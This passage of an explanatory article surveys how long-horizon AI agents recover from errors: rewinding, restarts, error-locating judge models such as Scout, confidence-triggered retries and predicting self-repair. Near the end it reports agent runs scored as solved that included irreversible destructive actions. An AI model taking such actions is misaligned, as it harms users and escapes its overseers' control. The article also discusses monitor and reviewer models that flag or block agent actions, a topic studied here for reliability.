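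With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents solved the most assignments by rewinding. Agents that continued solved 62.2% with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini, and stopped making progress earliest. Those that restarted with notes solved more than those that continued, but didn't consistently get further through the list of requirements. The results support keeping part of the work, but the agents had help deciding when to rewind. Each time they submitted their work, an automatic check showed them the first requirement they hadn't met.

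Without such a check, the agent has to decide for itself when to go back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a similar tool and tells it to go back when its actions repeat without progress, contradict earlier findings or rest on an assumption it now treats as false. An agent that still treats the assumption as true has no reason to use the tool. Trained backtracking, as in Beresnev and colleagues' work, has the same weakness when a dead end isn't obvious.

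### Can another model raise the alarm?

Agents rarely catch their first mistake when nothing has visibly broken. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* estimates that they do so in about one run in seven. A failed test can show that something went wrong, but many tasks have no tests, so another model has to read the run.

Large general-purpose models are poor at finding the first mistake in a long run. The paper tested six, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They picked the right step in 7.2% to 26.8% of the faulty runs on software tasks, and in 22.7% to 32.3% on command-line tasks. They did better on short runs in biology, where the best model reached 63.2%. They often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the faulty software runs. That may be good enough for cutting a run back, if the program cuts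 a few steps before the one the model picked to be safe.

A restart only requires knowing that a run has gone wrong, which is easier. The paper's figures for software runs show how well three of the models would tell when a run has gone wrong. The last column applies their rates to the invented example above.

| Model | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Success in the restart example |
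|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 61% |

All three would improve only slightly on 59%. GPT-5.5 would interrupt more than half of the sound runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 would miss two-thirds of the faulty ones. These models also read finished runs, and an alarm that has to act early would have less information.

A much smaller model did better after training on this task. The researchers trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. It first imitated written explanations of those labels and then practised with reinforcement learning. Most steps in a run are right, so a model can score well by approving everything. To prevent this, most of the reward for a faulty run was

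(share of right steps approved) × (share of wrong steps flagged),

which is zero for a model that approves every step. The paper reports that Scout located first mistakes better than the large models did.

Scout can also choose among finished runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with about five runs each, it scored every run and kept the one it judged most likely to be right. The chosen runs solved 90.2% of the tasks, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of seven or eight tasks. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%, and choosing with Gemini 3 Flash gave 80.9%, so extra attempts help little without a good judge.

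The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, choosing with Scout scored 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent. In biology, which was not in Scout's training data, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Most of the training runs were command-line runs, which may explain why Scout helped most there. Choosing doesn't repair a failed attempt, so it works only when at least one attempt has avoided the mistake or recovered from it. Running several attempts also costs more than running one.

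### A model's own confidence as the alarm

A model's stated confidence is a cheaper signal than another model's judgement. Cao and colleagues used a program that retries Claude Sonnet 4.6's doubtful answers, following a rule they fitted on 100 separate problems. It raised accuracy by 8.6 points with an average of 2.4 attempts per question, and increased the cost from $0.29 to $0.78. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer cost $0.45 and raised accuracy by about four points, which was a larger gain per extra dollar but a smaller gain overall.

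Confidence scores varied more than five times as much between questions as between attempts at the same question. In a test of 100 questions, choosing the most confident of four answers gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as a single attempt. The program therefore uses confidence only to decide whether to try again, and hides the scores from the step that picks the answer.

An alarm that mainly detects hard questions can still be useful, even though restarts help least when difficulty causes the failures. Retries helped most on the low-confidence questions, so the model could answer many of them correctly.

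Hiding the old reasoning from each new attempt probably helped too. In the same test, showing it lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 40.0%. With only 100 questions, this difference could be chance, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions in the context hurt performance.

### When to leave the agent alone

Some alarms about real errors are unnecessary, since agents in *When to Intervene?* repaired about half of their errors by themselves. The paper introduces ReCoF, a system that predicts whether an agent will repair an error unaided. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the one where the error occurs. ReCoF combines a language model's assessment with predictions from classifiers trained to detect patterns in the text and screenshots of past errors.

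ReCoF correctly predicted whether the model would repair its error in roughly 75% of the 238 test cases. Always predicting a repair would have been right about 61% of the time, judging from the paper's figures. ReCoF identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to repair, 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 59% of Kimi K2.5's. A program that intervened only when ReCoF predicted no repair would therefore miss 25% to 41% of the unrepaired errors, depending on the model.

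In practice, it would probably miss more. ReCoF starts from errors that people have already confirmed, but a working system would have to find them first. The researchers also didn't intervene in any run, so they don't know whether help would have fixed the errors that agents left unrepaired.

Waiting is often reasonable, unless the next step might do lasting damage. Agents that repair an error usually do so quickly, so a program could let the agent continue briefly and step in only if the error remained.

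### What a restart can't undo

Zhuang and colleagues' system restores the agent's working folder, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Restarting may make things worse. If an agent orders nine trophies when it should have ordered ten, and a restart removes the order from its context, the new attempt may order ten more. A note about the first order would help, but only if the agent or the program can detect that the order went through.

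Choosing among several runs has the same problem, because each run needs its own copy of the environment. Copies are easy to make for a programming test, but five agents can't each send the same customer a different reply and then have a checker pick the best one.

A checker that looks only at the result can also approve a run that did harm along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible destructive action. The count is a range because the two models that judged the actions disagreed. A simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions that one of the models identified.

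Repeating work takes extra computation even when everything can be undone. Wang and colleagues' restarts with old code raised the share of tasks solved by 3 to 4 percentage points on three open models, but used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens, with an alarm set to stop about 10% of runs that would have succeeded. Stopping likely failures without restarting them reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% across four models, with the alarm set to stop about 5% of such runs. An earlier alarm would waste less work but would be based on less evidence. In Hu and colleagues' long office tasks, the first clear sign of an error often came only at the final step.

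Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before the agent takes them. Zhuang and colleagues also tested this, using a separate model to review each action and block any that looked unsafe. The reviewer made GPT-5.4 perform markedly worse and made little difference to GPT-5.4 mini. Their agents worked in a controlled environment where mistakes did little harm, so the test captured the loss from blocking useful actions but little of the benefit from blocking harmful ones. Reviewing only purchases, messages and deletions might avoid much of that loss, since most of an agent's steps are other kinds of action.
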